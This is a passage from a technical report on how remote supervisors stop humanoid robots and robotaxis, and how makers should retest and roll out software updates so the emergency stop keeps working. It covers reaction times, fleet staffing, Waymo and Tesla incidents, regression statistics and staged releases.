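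Retraining a policy on logs from deployed robots can teach it to avoid tasks that people interrupted. If someone stops a robot on its way to fetch a box, and the log shows only that the robot set off and earned no reward, even Q-learning will assign a low value to fetching boxes. The log has to mark each stop as an outside intervention so that engineers can keep it from counting against whatever the robot was doing.

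## What a remote supervisor can and cannot do

Even if software updates cannot alter a robot's stop button, a person still has to press it in time. Most measurements of how long that takes come from cars, because researchers have studied drivers and the remote staff of driverless taxis far more than supervisors of walking robots.

### From the first sign of danger to standstill

To end a dangerous situation, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide to act and press the stop button. The command then has to reach the robot, and the robot has to stop. Steering or advising a robot involves more steps. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts describe a process in which the remote operator gets a notification, assesses the situation, sends commands and watches the vehicle carry them out before disconnecting.

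The human steps usually take the longest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments in which drivers were asked to take over from an automated car. They took 2.72 seconds on average, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These drivers were sitting in the car and received an alert. A supervisor who receives no alert has to spot the danger first, although pressing a stop button is simpler than taking the wheel.

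How quickly a remote supervisor responds depends a lot on what they were doing beforehand. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes trials with remote drivers and a real automated vehicle. Drivers who had been reading reacted 5.3 seconds later on average when the vehicle needed them. They also took 4.2 seconds longer over important decisions, although the two delays may overlap.

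The radio link adds much less. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average of 47 ms for a command to reach a test vehicle and a reply to return. Commercial links are slower. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 ms between the company's robotaxis and its American staff, and 250 ms for staff abroad. The delay counts twice because the video takes time to reach the supervisor and the command takes time to reach the vehicle.

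The table combines these figures with the slowest standstill time of the Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell. The result is a rough estimate because the numbers come from different machines and people.

| Step | Attentive supervisor | Supervisor who was reading |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing, understanding, deciding and pressing | 2.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Picture and command over the link | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
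| Total | 4.0 s | 9.3 s |

The first stopping-distance example assumed that the supervisor reacts within one second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s needed 1.55 m to stop. If the supervisor takes 2.7 seconds to react, the robot needs about 3.3 m. If the supervisor was reading, it needs about 8.6 m.

### Hazards that are over too soon

Whether a remote stop can help depends on how long the danger takes to develop. In the next table, the robot walks at 1 m/s and any moving person at 1.6 m/s.

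| Hazard | Time until harm | Attentive supervisor in time? | Supervisor who was reading in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out 1 m ahead and walks towards the robot | 0.4 s | No | No |
| The robot stops correcting a lean of 1°, which grows to 30° | About 1 s | No | No |
| Someone walks towards the robot from 5 m away | 1.9 s | No | No |
| The robot heads for a staircase 6 m ahead | 6 s | Yes | No |
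| The robot leaves its area and heads for someone standing 20 m away | 20 s | Yes | Yes |

When people are close, only an on-board protective stop is fast enough. A robot that is already toppling needs working balance software, and a stop of any kind does little to help it. In the staircase case, a supervisor with the average response time of 2.7 seconds could act in time, but one who takes five seconds would be too late.

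An alert from the robot helps only if it comes early. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two production-style driving systems in real cars. When the systems could not handle a situation, they alerted the driver to take over about half a second before the car left its lane. A humanoid that alerts its supervisor only after losing its footing would leave just as little time to respond.

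A robotaxi collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows the same limit. According to the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked, hit a student who was on foot and stopped almost immediately. The student reported minor injuries. At 17 mph, a car covers about 21 m in 2.7 seconds, so a remote person who saw the student at the same moment as the car could hardly have stopped it sooner. A remote agent in Michigan helped after the collision by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

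### When the robot changes but the supervisor's expectations do not

After a few months, supervisors know where a robot slows down, how close it passes to people and what it tends to do just before something goes wrong. This lets them glance at a screen and look closely only when something seems odd. An update can suddenly make that knowledge outdated, even if the communication link and the stop control still work perfectly.

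A new task policy can lower the maker's count of a robot's errors but raise the number that nobody stops. Suppose a robot makes ten dangerous errors a month and visibly hesitates before nine of them. Its supervisor learns to watch for the hesitation and misses only one error a month. A new policy cuts the errors to five, but the robot now moves more smoothly and hesitates before only two, so the supervisor misses three.

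A supervisor can also stop a robot that is working correctly. A robot with a new route planner may swing wide around a pallet, which looks like a fault to someone used to the old route. After stopping it needlessly a few times, the supervisor may hesitate when it strays because of a real fault.

A robot's reliability can make supervision worse, because a supervisor who rarely has to act gets little practice and has less reason to keep watching. The Newcastle trials suggest that a supervisor who has started reading would respond after a delay of several seconds. An update that makes the robot safer on its own could therefore also make its supervisor slower to stop it remotely.

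It is unclear how large these effects are. No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly people supervising a walking robot stopped it before and after its software changed.

The closest recent evidence is *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 people watched a simulated self-driving ground vehicle and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 m/s. These vehicles could approach the ground vehicle from eight positions on one level and the drone from 14 positions on three levels. Participants used camera views, a vibrating vest or both, with three trials for each of the six combinations of machine and interface.

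Operators reported less awareness and a higher workload with the drone, mainly because the situation was more demanding and they understood it less well. The vest improved their awareness without adding to their workload, with or without the cameras. An update that lets a robot move in new ways, or exposes it to hazards from new directions, may likewise make it harder to supervise, and a better display might partly offset this.

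The study offers little evidence about stopping a robot in time, though, because participants rated their own awareness after each trial and had no vehicle to stop. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the rating scale tracks people's confidence more closely than their factual knowledge. This weakness matters here because a supervisor with outdated expectations may be confident and wrong.

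### How many supervisors a fleet needs

One supervisor can look after many robots as long as they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 robots each need one minute of help every two hours. The average number of busy supervisors is

1,000 × 1/120 ≈ 8.3

Nine supervisors would be enough only if the requests came at even intervals. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for such queues (Erlang C) predicts that about three in four would wait, and the average wait would exceed a minute. With 15 supervisors, fewer than three requests in 100 would wait.

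A bad update breaks the assumption that requests for help arrive at random. Suppose a new task policy makes every robot hesitate at a floor marking that they all reach early in the shift. If all 1,000 ask for help within ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute, and the fleet needs 100 supervisors. The 15 on duty would handle 150 requests in those ten minutes. The other 850 robots would still be waiting, and the last would wait almost an hour.

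*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) uses queueing theory to estimate staffing for automated cars that merge onto a highway. In its analysis, covering every critical moment requires as many operators as the largest number of such moments that occur at once. A smaller staff can achieve a chosen level of reliability and costs less, but a fault shared by the whole fleet produces a peak too large for that staff to cover. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a much larger peak, in which automated vehicles make 147,000 requests for a remote driver at once. The paper puts the number of remote drivers in the United States at 19,072, far too few to answer them.

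How many robots one person can supervise also depends on the kind of help the robots need. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study of drones, one experienced operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft but control the missions of no more than three. Stopping robots takes less attention than steering them, and with the right software one person can stop 1,000 with a single command. Restarting them may still take a separate decision for each robot.

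### The San Francisco power cut

Alphabet's Waymo runs the best-documented fleet of this kind. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent and wait for confirmation that it is safe to cross.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

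KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport authority (SFCTA) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because they mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles. The disruption was still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A California law limited the wait on such calls to 30 seconds from July 2026.

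The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the driving software mostly worked. The problem was the rule for when a car should request help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. With a small fleet, an unnecessary request takes an agent a few seconds. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If the same number had been working in December and all 829 cars had requested help at once, each agent would have had about 12 cars waiting, not counting cars in other cities.

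Remote staff may not be able to clear a jam by answering robots' questions one at a time. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. Coordinating this is difficult for staff who treat each car as a separate case, as it would be in a warehouse aisle full of stalled humanoids.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are sensible but specific to traffic lights. A software update could cause a surge in requests about something nobody has thought to monitor.

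### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The trouble in San Francisco came from too few answers, but in Austin, Texas, a remote agent gave a wrong one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

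Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the bus. The NTSB is still investigating and has not said why the agent got it wrong. A month earlier, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars after similar incidents. The preliminary report does not link that update to the agent's mistake.

The car was in a safe state until a person told it to leave. Waymo says that its software can reject an agent's advice, and the other American companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned gave similar assurances. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. That doubt seems justified, because a car that queries an agent about whether a bus is loading children has little basis for overruling the answer.

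It should therefore be easier to stop a robot remotely than to give it permission to move. A mistaken stop usually just causes a delay, if the robot can stop safely where it is, but mistaken permission can send it back among people. A maker could let any supervisor stop a robot but require confirmation from a second person or an independent sensor before it moves off near people. Using a second person would add to the workload, which is a real drawback during a surge.

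### Taking a whole fleet out of service

A company can also override its robots by keeping all of them away from situations they handle badly. Waymo did this in May 2026, after an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane in late April and ended up in a creek. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo paused service in the city and later recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might keep driving after detecting a flooded lane they could not cross.

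The Next Web reported that Waymo sent a software patch to its entire fleet. Less than two weeks later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities and paused highway trips while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

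Highway trips later resumed, and the problem recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. As in May, the interim remedy was to keep the cars off the affected roads.

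None of these reports attributes the original faults to a new software version, but the May patch shows that an update meant to fix a dangerous behavior can fail to do so. Withdrawing the fleet requires someone to compare incidents across cities and decide that they form a pattern, though nobody has to react within seconds. An agent who answers one car's question at a time is poorly placed to do this. The maker of a humanoid robot could give supervisors a similar control, such as one that keeps every updated robot away from loading docks.

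### Safety measure or only assistance?

Companies and their critics disagree about whether remote staff make a robot safe or merely help one that is already safe. Waymo says its staff only help. They don't continuously watch the cars, and they give advice only when a car sends a request. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but the company says this has happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Markey's office says Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph.

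The argument for the first view is that a person may catch the software's mistakes. *Beyond safety drivers* proposes a national monitoring system for driverless vehicles, modelled on air traffic control, and argues that it could greatly improve safety. Markey's office is more cautious, but it considers remote staff important to safe operation and wants binding standards for them. All seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on them.

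Waymo's position that its cars are "already safe" while they wait for a remote supervisor fits the timing better. A remote supervisor cannot react in time to protect someone who steps in front of a robot, and a company that relied on one to do so would be taking a serious risk. But "already safe" is a strong claim, because a waiting car can still obstruct others. In San Francisco, cars that were waiting for an answer, as Waymo had designed them to, held up emergency crews.

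A remote supervisor may also be the only protection against some slow hazards. If a humanoid has the wrong map and walks towards a ward full of patients, its safety controller may not detect a problem until someone is close. A supervisor would have perhaps half a minute to notice. A maker could reasonably count the remote stop as a safety measure in such cases if it has timed real supervisors with the current software, including when they are bored, and has enough supervisors to handle a surge in demand.

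A maker that says its remote supervisors only assist the robot must show that the robot can wait safely even if a supervisor never answers. This is harder for a standing humanoid than for a parked car.

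## Retesting the stop after an update, and releasing the update safely

A maker's test results, such as its supervisors' timings and its robots' fall counts, apply only to the software version it tested, so after each update it has to decide which results still hold. Repeating every test for every release could take weeks, but without any retesting the maker would be trusting that the update did not affect the stop.

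### Tracing what a change affects

Functional-safety engineers use an impact analysis to decide what work to repeat after a software change. IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires this analysis before anyone modifies released software. According to exida, a safety consultancy, it must identify the affected software modules and the earlier development work that engineers have to repeat.

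A checklist from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing such systems, gives the steps in more detail:

1. A written request states the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers identify the modules that will change and the modules that depend on them.
3. They test both groups again.
4. They revalidate the complete system and run regression tests, which check that what used to work still does.
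5. They record the results together with the exact software and hardware versions.

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that ties each safety claim to its evidence. When a part changes, engineers can use the safety case to find the claims that depend on it. For example, the claim that a robot comes to a stop within 0.94 m of losing its link depends on the robot's top speed, the timeout, the reaction time and the braking. New drive firmware may change the braking, so engineers have to measure it again. A new operator app probably changes none of these factors, but it may replace the list of stop endpoints, which undermines a different claim, that pressing the stop button has any effect.

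Changes to the tools that build the software count too. CASS treats a change in compiler optimisation as a significant modification, even if nobody has edited the program. For example, when Universal Robots moved to 64-bit processing, tiny rounding differences could alter the position of an arm's elbow.

### Why this fails for a retrained model

Impact analysis works for ordinary code because engineers can trace how one part affects another. A routine that estimates battery charge cannot change where the robot puts its foot unless it shares data, memory or processor time with the code that controls foot placement, and engineers can check for each of these.

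A retrained model has no such boundaries, because training can adjust every weight in the network at once, and any weight may contribute to any movement. A maker that adds 100 demonstrations of opening a fridge may also change how the robot turns while carrying a box. A list of the behaviours that retraining could affect would therefore include all of them.

A better average score can hide new failures. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old policy allows a safe stop in 90 of 100 test situations and the new one in 91. The update may have fixed one situation and broken none, or fixed six and broken five. A site where one of those five situations occurs every day is worse off after the update.

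Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show how much an average can hide. They tested whether video models could tell the physically possible clip from the impossible one in each of 506 pairs, and ran each pair under four settings, such as different numbers of video frames. They then changed only the test software for Meta's V-JEPA 2, not the model itself.

One change raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of correct pairs fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more pairs split two-two across the four settings, and the calculation leaves those pairs out. Results got worse for 114 of the 506 pairs and better for 100.

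This was a test of judging videos, with one model and two changes that the team picked afterwards, so its numbers do not carry over to robots, although its method does. A maker should run the old and new versions from the same list of situations, compare them case by case, and inspect every stop that used to work and now fails. The maker should also give the test software its own version number, since a change in that software can look like a change in the robot.

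*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) reports a similar problem in a robot that acts through programs written by an AI model. A higher score on selected tests did not show that previously working programs would still work. In one replay of a coffee mug task, bypassing a single newer check was enough for the old program to succeed. The study's remedy is to test each fix on the failure it targets, on related cases and on earlier successes it might affect.

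Impact analysis is still useful when a robot uses a learned model. If a separate safety controller limits the robot to 1.0 m/s, a claim that depends only on that limit still holds after the model is retrained. The maker needs evidence that the model cannot interfere with the controller. Such evidence is also expected under CASS wherever safety software and other software share a device.

### Which stop tests each update calls for

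The table gives a reasonable minimum for a walking robot.

| Update | What it may change | Stop tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator app | Registration of the stop button, heartbeats, what the screen shows | Press every stop button, including those in other companies' apps; freeze the app and close it; compare the screen with the robot's real state |
| Network software | Gaps between heartbeats, switching between access points | Walk the whole site and log the gaps; break the link in several ways; time each standstill |
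| Drive firmware | Braking, joint stiffness, removal of power | Measure the stopping distance at top speed and full load; stop in mid-step; measure whether motor power really goes off |
| Task policy | Speed, posture, routes, processor load | Record the states the new policy enters; simulate a stop from each; repeat the riskiest on a robot; time the stop while the computer is busy |
| Fallback controller | The whole movement from the stop command to the safe state | All the tests for drive firmware and task policy, plus new training for any monitor that predicts whether a stop will succeed |

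If a release changes several parts, the maker has to test the final combination. Drive firmware that passed its tests with last month's task policy may fail them with a new policy that makes the robot walk faster.

The app tests are fairly quick. A button that the app has disconnected will usually fail every time, so a few presses are enough to find the fault. Stops in mid-step are harder to test because the outcome depends on the floor, the load and the moment in the stride, so a robot that has stopped safely 50 times may still fall on the next stop.

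### How many successful stops are enough

Suppose each stop fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is roughly p = 3/n. The table gives exact values.

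| Stops without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

The top row matches the lost-link trials on the Unitree G1 at Siemens, where all 12 stops succeeded. Those trials alone do not rule out that the robot falls in one stop out of five.

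Showing that at least 99.9% of stops succeed takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours for one robot. The maker has to start the count again after every update that could affect the result. If one stop fails, the maker needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. Ten robots can split the trials, but each failed trial may break a robot.

Comparing two versions also takes many trials. Suppose the old version stops safely 98% of the time and the new one 94%, so the update has tripled the failure rate. In 50 trials of each, the old version will fail about once and the new one about three times. By chance, the worse version will do as well as the better one, or better, in about 22% of such comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the maker needs about 380 trials of each version, or 25 hours in all.

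These figures also assume that the test stops resemble real ones. Three thousand stops from a slow walk on a clean floor provide little evidence of how a robot will behave if someone presses the button while it is leaning over a conveyor.

### Replaying stops in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of stops overnight without breaking anything. Sun and colleagues record a robot's states and simulate a stop from each, which suits this purpose well. The recordings have to come from the new task policy, because old ones leave out any movements the update introduced. If the simulator's floor friction is wrong, the resulting error will be the same in every run, so more runs won't reduce it.

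One remedy is to repeat some of the simulated trials on a real robot and correct for the difference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with the formula

estimate = average result in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result)

where the second average covers only the trials that the team ran both ways. Suppose 970 of 1,000 simulated stops succeed, and the maker repeats 50 of them on a robot. If 49 of those 50 succeeded in simulation but only 47 on the robot, the correction is −2/50, or −4 percentage points, and the estimate falls from 97% to 93%.

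In experiments with robot arms handling objects, the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials for an equally precise result. This saving is useful but modest, and it disappeared when the simulator differed too much from reality. When a stop must be very reliable, the correction limits how precise the result can be. Even if the simulator and the robot agree in all 50 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of cases, which is far too uncertain to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

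### Testing where failure is likely

A maker can also concentrate its trials on states near the boundary of the safe-stoppable set, where stops are most likely to fail. This finds faults faster, but the share of failed trials is no longer an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

Suppose the robot spends 5% of its shift near the boundary. One stop in five fails there and none fail elsewhere, so the true failure rate is 1%. If the maker runs 80% of its trials near the boundary, 16% of all trials will fail. To recover the true rate, the maker can weight each result by how common its state is in daily use relative to the trials.

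The weights may be wrong after an update. If a new task policy spends 10% of the shift near the boundary, the real failure rate doubles to 2%, even though the test results from each state haven't changed. Badithela and colleagues raise a similar objection to this kind of weighting in simulations of self-driving cars. They argue that engineers find it hard to model how often each situation occurs in the real world, which can bias the guarantee. Boundary tests are therefore better for finding faults than for stating a success rate.

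### Stopping a test early

A tester who checks the results after every few trials and stops as soon as one version looks better will declare too many false winners, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Sequential tests correct for this.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tried a statistical test called STEP on a two-armed robot that folded a towel. They compared two versions from the same training run, much as a maker would compare an update with its predecessor. Over 50 trials each, the earlier version succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each to distinguish them. But for two other policies, which succeeded in putting a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials of each were not enough to reach a decision.

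A newer method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence value of 1 and multiply it after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

r₁ and r₀ are the two versions' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair of scores counts. The test ends when the value reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false result below 5%.

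When the test checks whether an update has made the stop worse, r₁ is the old version's score. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the value grows by 50% each time the old version stops safely and the new one falls. It halves when the old version falls and the new one stops safely, and stays the same if both succeed or both fail. The test would end after eight pairs in which only the old version succeeds, if there are none in which only the new one does.

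Partial scores cut the number of trials from 2,000 to 598 on recorded data from simulated robot tasks, and from 500 to 286 on real robots. For a stop, a partial score could measure how far the robot tips before it recovers, so that a near-fall also counts as evidence.

These methods work less well when stops are reliable and each result is only a pass or fail. If the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the new one 94%, both get the same result in about 92 of every 100 pairs, and those pairs don't help tell the versions apart. Ending the test early also helps mainly when the update is bad. A version that fails 5% of its stops will probably fail at least once in the first 59 trials, and the maker can reject it then. A version that never fails still has to complete all 3,000 trials to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

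A test that ends without a decision does not show that the two versions are equally safe. The carrot policies' measured success rates differed by eight percentage points, but the test could not confirm a difference. A maker that releases an update because 50 trials showed "no significant difference" has little evidence that the update is as safe as the previous version.

N-SCORE also assumes that trials are independent and run under the same conditions. That assumption fails if motors heat up during a long session or rubber soles wear smooth.

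### Learned world simulators

A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on many videos of robots. Given a camera image and the robot's next movements, it generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to those images, so it can be run without a real robot or a hand-built simulation.

These simulators have become good at ranking policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy in generated video and in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also tested eight policies, and its simulator's scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots. The whole evaluation takes 100 hours on one Nvidia chip, or less if several chips share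 the work.

Ranking policies is easier than measuring a rare failure. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies correctly, with success rates that differed from a conventional simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average. That works well for policies that succeed between 29% and 85% of the time, but the maker of a stop may need to distinguish a 99.9% success rate from 99.0%, a difference of only 0.9 points.

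A more worrying weakness is that many of these networks were trained mostly on examples of robots succeeding. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one model 484 movement sequences known to fail, and it rated about 80% of them as likely successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a humanoid that fails to lift a milk carton, while the generated video shows it lifting the carton easily.

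This bias is especially harmful when checking updates. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two such simulators overestimated weak policies more than strong ones, which shrank the gap between the policies' scores. An update that made a robot worse could therefore look almost as good as the version it replaced.

Xu and colleagues retrained four models with extra training on failures, which reduced the share of failures rated as successes to an average of 38%. However, in the model they analysed most closely, the share of successful movements wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

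None of these studies tested emergency stops. The eight-second limit on Choromanski and colleagues' videos would matter little, because a stop is short. But whether a humanoid stays upright depends on forces under its feet that a camera barely shows. These simulators are better used to suggest which situations to test physically. Choromanski and colleagues placed hazards in generated scenes and saw the robot touch a person's hand while reaching for a block. They then reproduced the unsafe behaviour with real props.

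### Installing the update

Once an update has passed its tests, the right version has to reach the right robot intact. The maker signs each package with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before installing anything. A valid signature shows that the package came from the maker and that nobody altered it on the way. The check does not test whether the software is safe, so a faulty release signed by the maker will still pass.

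CASS also calls for a check that the new software has completely and correctly replaced the old version. In one common design, the robot has two storage areas. It writes the new version into the spare one, checks it, and switches to it at the next restart. If the connection drops partway through the update, the old version is still usable.

A robot should install updates only in a safe state, which for a humanoid means sitting or lying down with its motors off and nothing in its hands. While its computer restarts, it cannot keep its balance or respond to a stop command. The motors should stay off until the remaining checks are complete.

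The next check is whether the software versions match. If five parts of a system (app, network software, drive firmware, task policy and fallback controller) each exist in three versions, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the maker will have tested only a few. Boston Dynamics warns in its release notes for Spot 4.1.0 that some updated sample programs do not work on robots with older software. Those programs only store data, but if a stop program had the same limitation, the supervisor's stop button would not work on those robots. The robot should compare all its versions, including those on the supervisor's device, with a list of tested combinations and keep its motors off if it finds no match.

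A short stop test can follow while the robot is still sitting:

1. Every stop device registers with the robot.
2. The robot switches on its motors without standing up.
3. The supervisor presses stop, and the robot measures whether motor power has gone off.
4. The supervisor restores power, the device stops sending heartbeats, and the robot measures how long it takes to react.
5. The robot stands up only if every result is within its limit.

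This check takes a minute or two and would reveal a disconnected button or a timeout that someone has set to an hour. It would probably miss a rare error such as the one that left drive power on in Universal Robots' arms. It also doesn't test stopping in mid-stride, so the first walk after an update should take place in an empty area and include a few deliberate stops.

### Releasing to a few robots first

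In a staged rollout, the maker sends the update to a small group of robots, watches them and then expands the group. It should decide beforehand what will halt the expansion, because staff who set the threshold after the first bad result will be tempted to explain that result away. Sensible criteria for the stop function are a single fall after a stop command, a robot taking longer than the tested limit to come to a standstill, or a clear rise in lost links.

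People rarely press the stop in ordinary operation, so a fleet can run for weeks without a single emergency stop. A clean record from those weeks is no evidence that the stop works. The maker therefore has to ask people to press the stop deliberately.

Suppose 20 robots each make five test stops a day. After three days the maker has 300 results. If the new version fails 1% of its stops, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those results is a failure. After 30 days the maker has 3,000 results, enough to support a claim that 99.9% of stops succeed, provided every test stop has succeeded. The tests take only ten minutes of each robot's day. But staff will sensibly clear the area and choose a calm moment for them, so the difficult stops beside a conveyor still need a separate test.

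### Tesla's update of October 2021

Tesla's experience with a driver-assistance update shows both how quickly a maker can withdraw software and how many vehicles a "limited" release can reach. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the timetable:

- **Saturday 23 October, late:** Tesla released the update over the air to cars in its early-access programme.
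- **Sunday 24 October:** Drivers began to report false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On others it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software or did both. By evening it had found the cause.
- **Monday 25 October:** After testing overnight, Tesla began to send out a corrected version and switched the safety features back on.
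- **Tuesday 26 October:** Tesla decided to issue a formal recall.

The regulator's account agrees. NHTSA said that Tesla "uninstalled" the release after the reports of false braking, according to Claims Journal (2021).

The cause was a lost connection between two chips, which could happen when the car woke from a mode that put one of them to sleep. The video-processing networks on that chip then ran irregularly and could misjudge other vehicles' speed. A test that always began with a full restart might have missed this fault, so a robot maker should also test the stop after the robot wakes from standby.

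In its original filing on 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 cars and reported that all but 17 already had the corrected software. In an amended filing in December, it raised the total to 11,728 and listed 39 customer reports that were or might have been related. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Those numbers give a rough idea of how large the first group should have been. Thirty-nine reports from 11,728 cars is about one per 300. If each car was equally likely to produce a report, a first group of 100 cars would have had only a 28% chance of producing any. With 1,000 cars, the chance would have been 96%, and more than 10,000 others would not have received the faulty update. A very small first group exposes fewer people to a fault but may miss it.

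Tesla's quick response of switching off the automatic system was sensible because the car's driver could still brake. A humanoid has no driver, so if an update makes its detection of people unreliable, switching the detection off and letting the robot carry on would be much worse than the false stops. The robot should stay seated until the maker has fixed the fault.

The overnight testing was also more convincing than it would be for a walking robot's stop, because Tesla could trigger the fault at will and check directly that the correction had removed it. A night is too short if a stop fails only once in several hundred attempts. One robot can make 360 test stops in 12 hours, and even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

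### When going back is unsafe

Rollback may restore a version with a broken stop, even though returning to software that has already worked seems cautious. Universal Robots found that some arms might keep their drive power after an emergency stop, and announced in *Software error interferes with Emergency Stop's removal of power* (2025) that the affected versions would no longer be available for download.

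That does not remove copies that customers have already saved, or the copy in a robot's second storage area. If a robot updates from a version with a stop fault to a corrected one, and the new software fails to start, a robot that automatically restores the old version will work again but still have the fault. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this, because the maker signed the old version too. The robot also needs a list of versions that it must not run, and it must be able to receive additions to that list without a full update.

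The old version may also no longer work with the equipment around it. Universal Robots reversed the signals that indicate whether an arm is moving, so a site had to change its PLC program to match. If the site restores the arm's old software but keeps the new PLC program, the PLC will again treat a moving arm as stationary. A similar mismatch can occur inside a humanoid if the task policy is rolled back but the drive firmware, which now brakes more softly, is not.

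A maker has to treat a rollback as another update, with its own impact analysis and stop tests. CASS calls for developers to be able to rebuild earlier versions exactly and to keep master copies for as long as the software is in use. For a robot, the master copy should cover everything that was tested together, including the settings, the operator's app and the required PLC program.

A rollback is easiest to test before the release. The maker can install the new version on a test robot, go back to the old one and repeat the stop tests. This also shows whether the old software can read settings that the new version has changed. If no earlier combination has a reliable stop, the maker has to keep the robots seated with their motors off until a corrected version passes. Idle robots are expensive for customers, which is a good reason to keep one older version approved and ready.

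## What law and standards require when a robot's software changes

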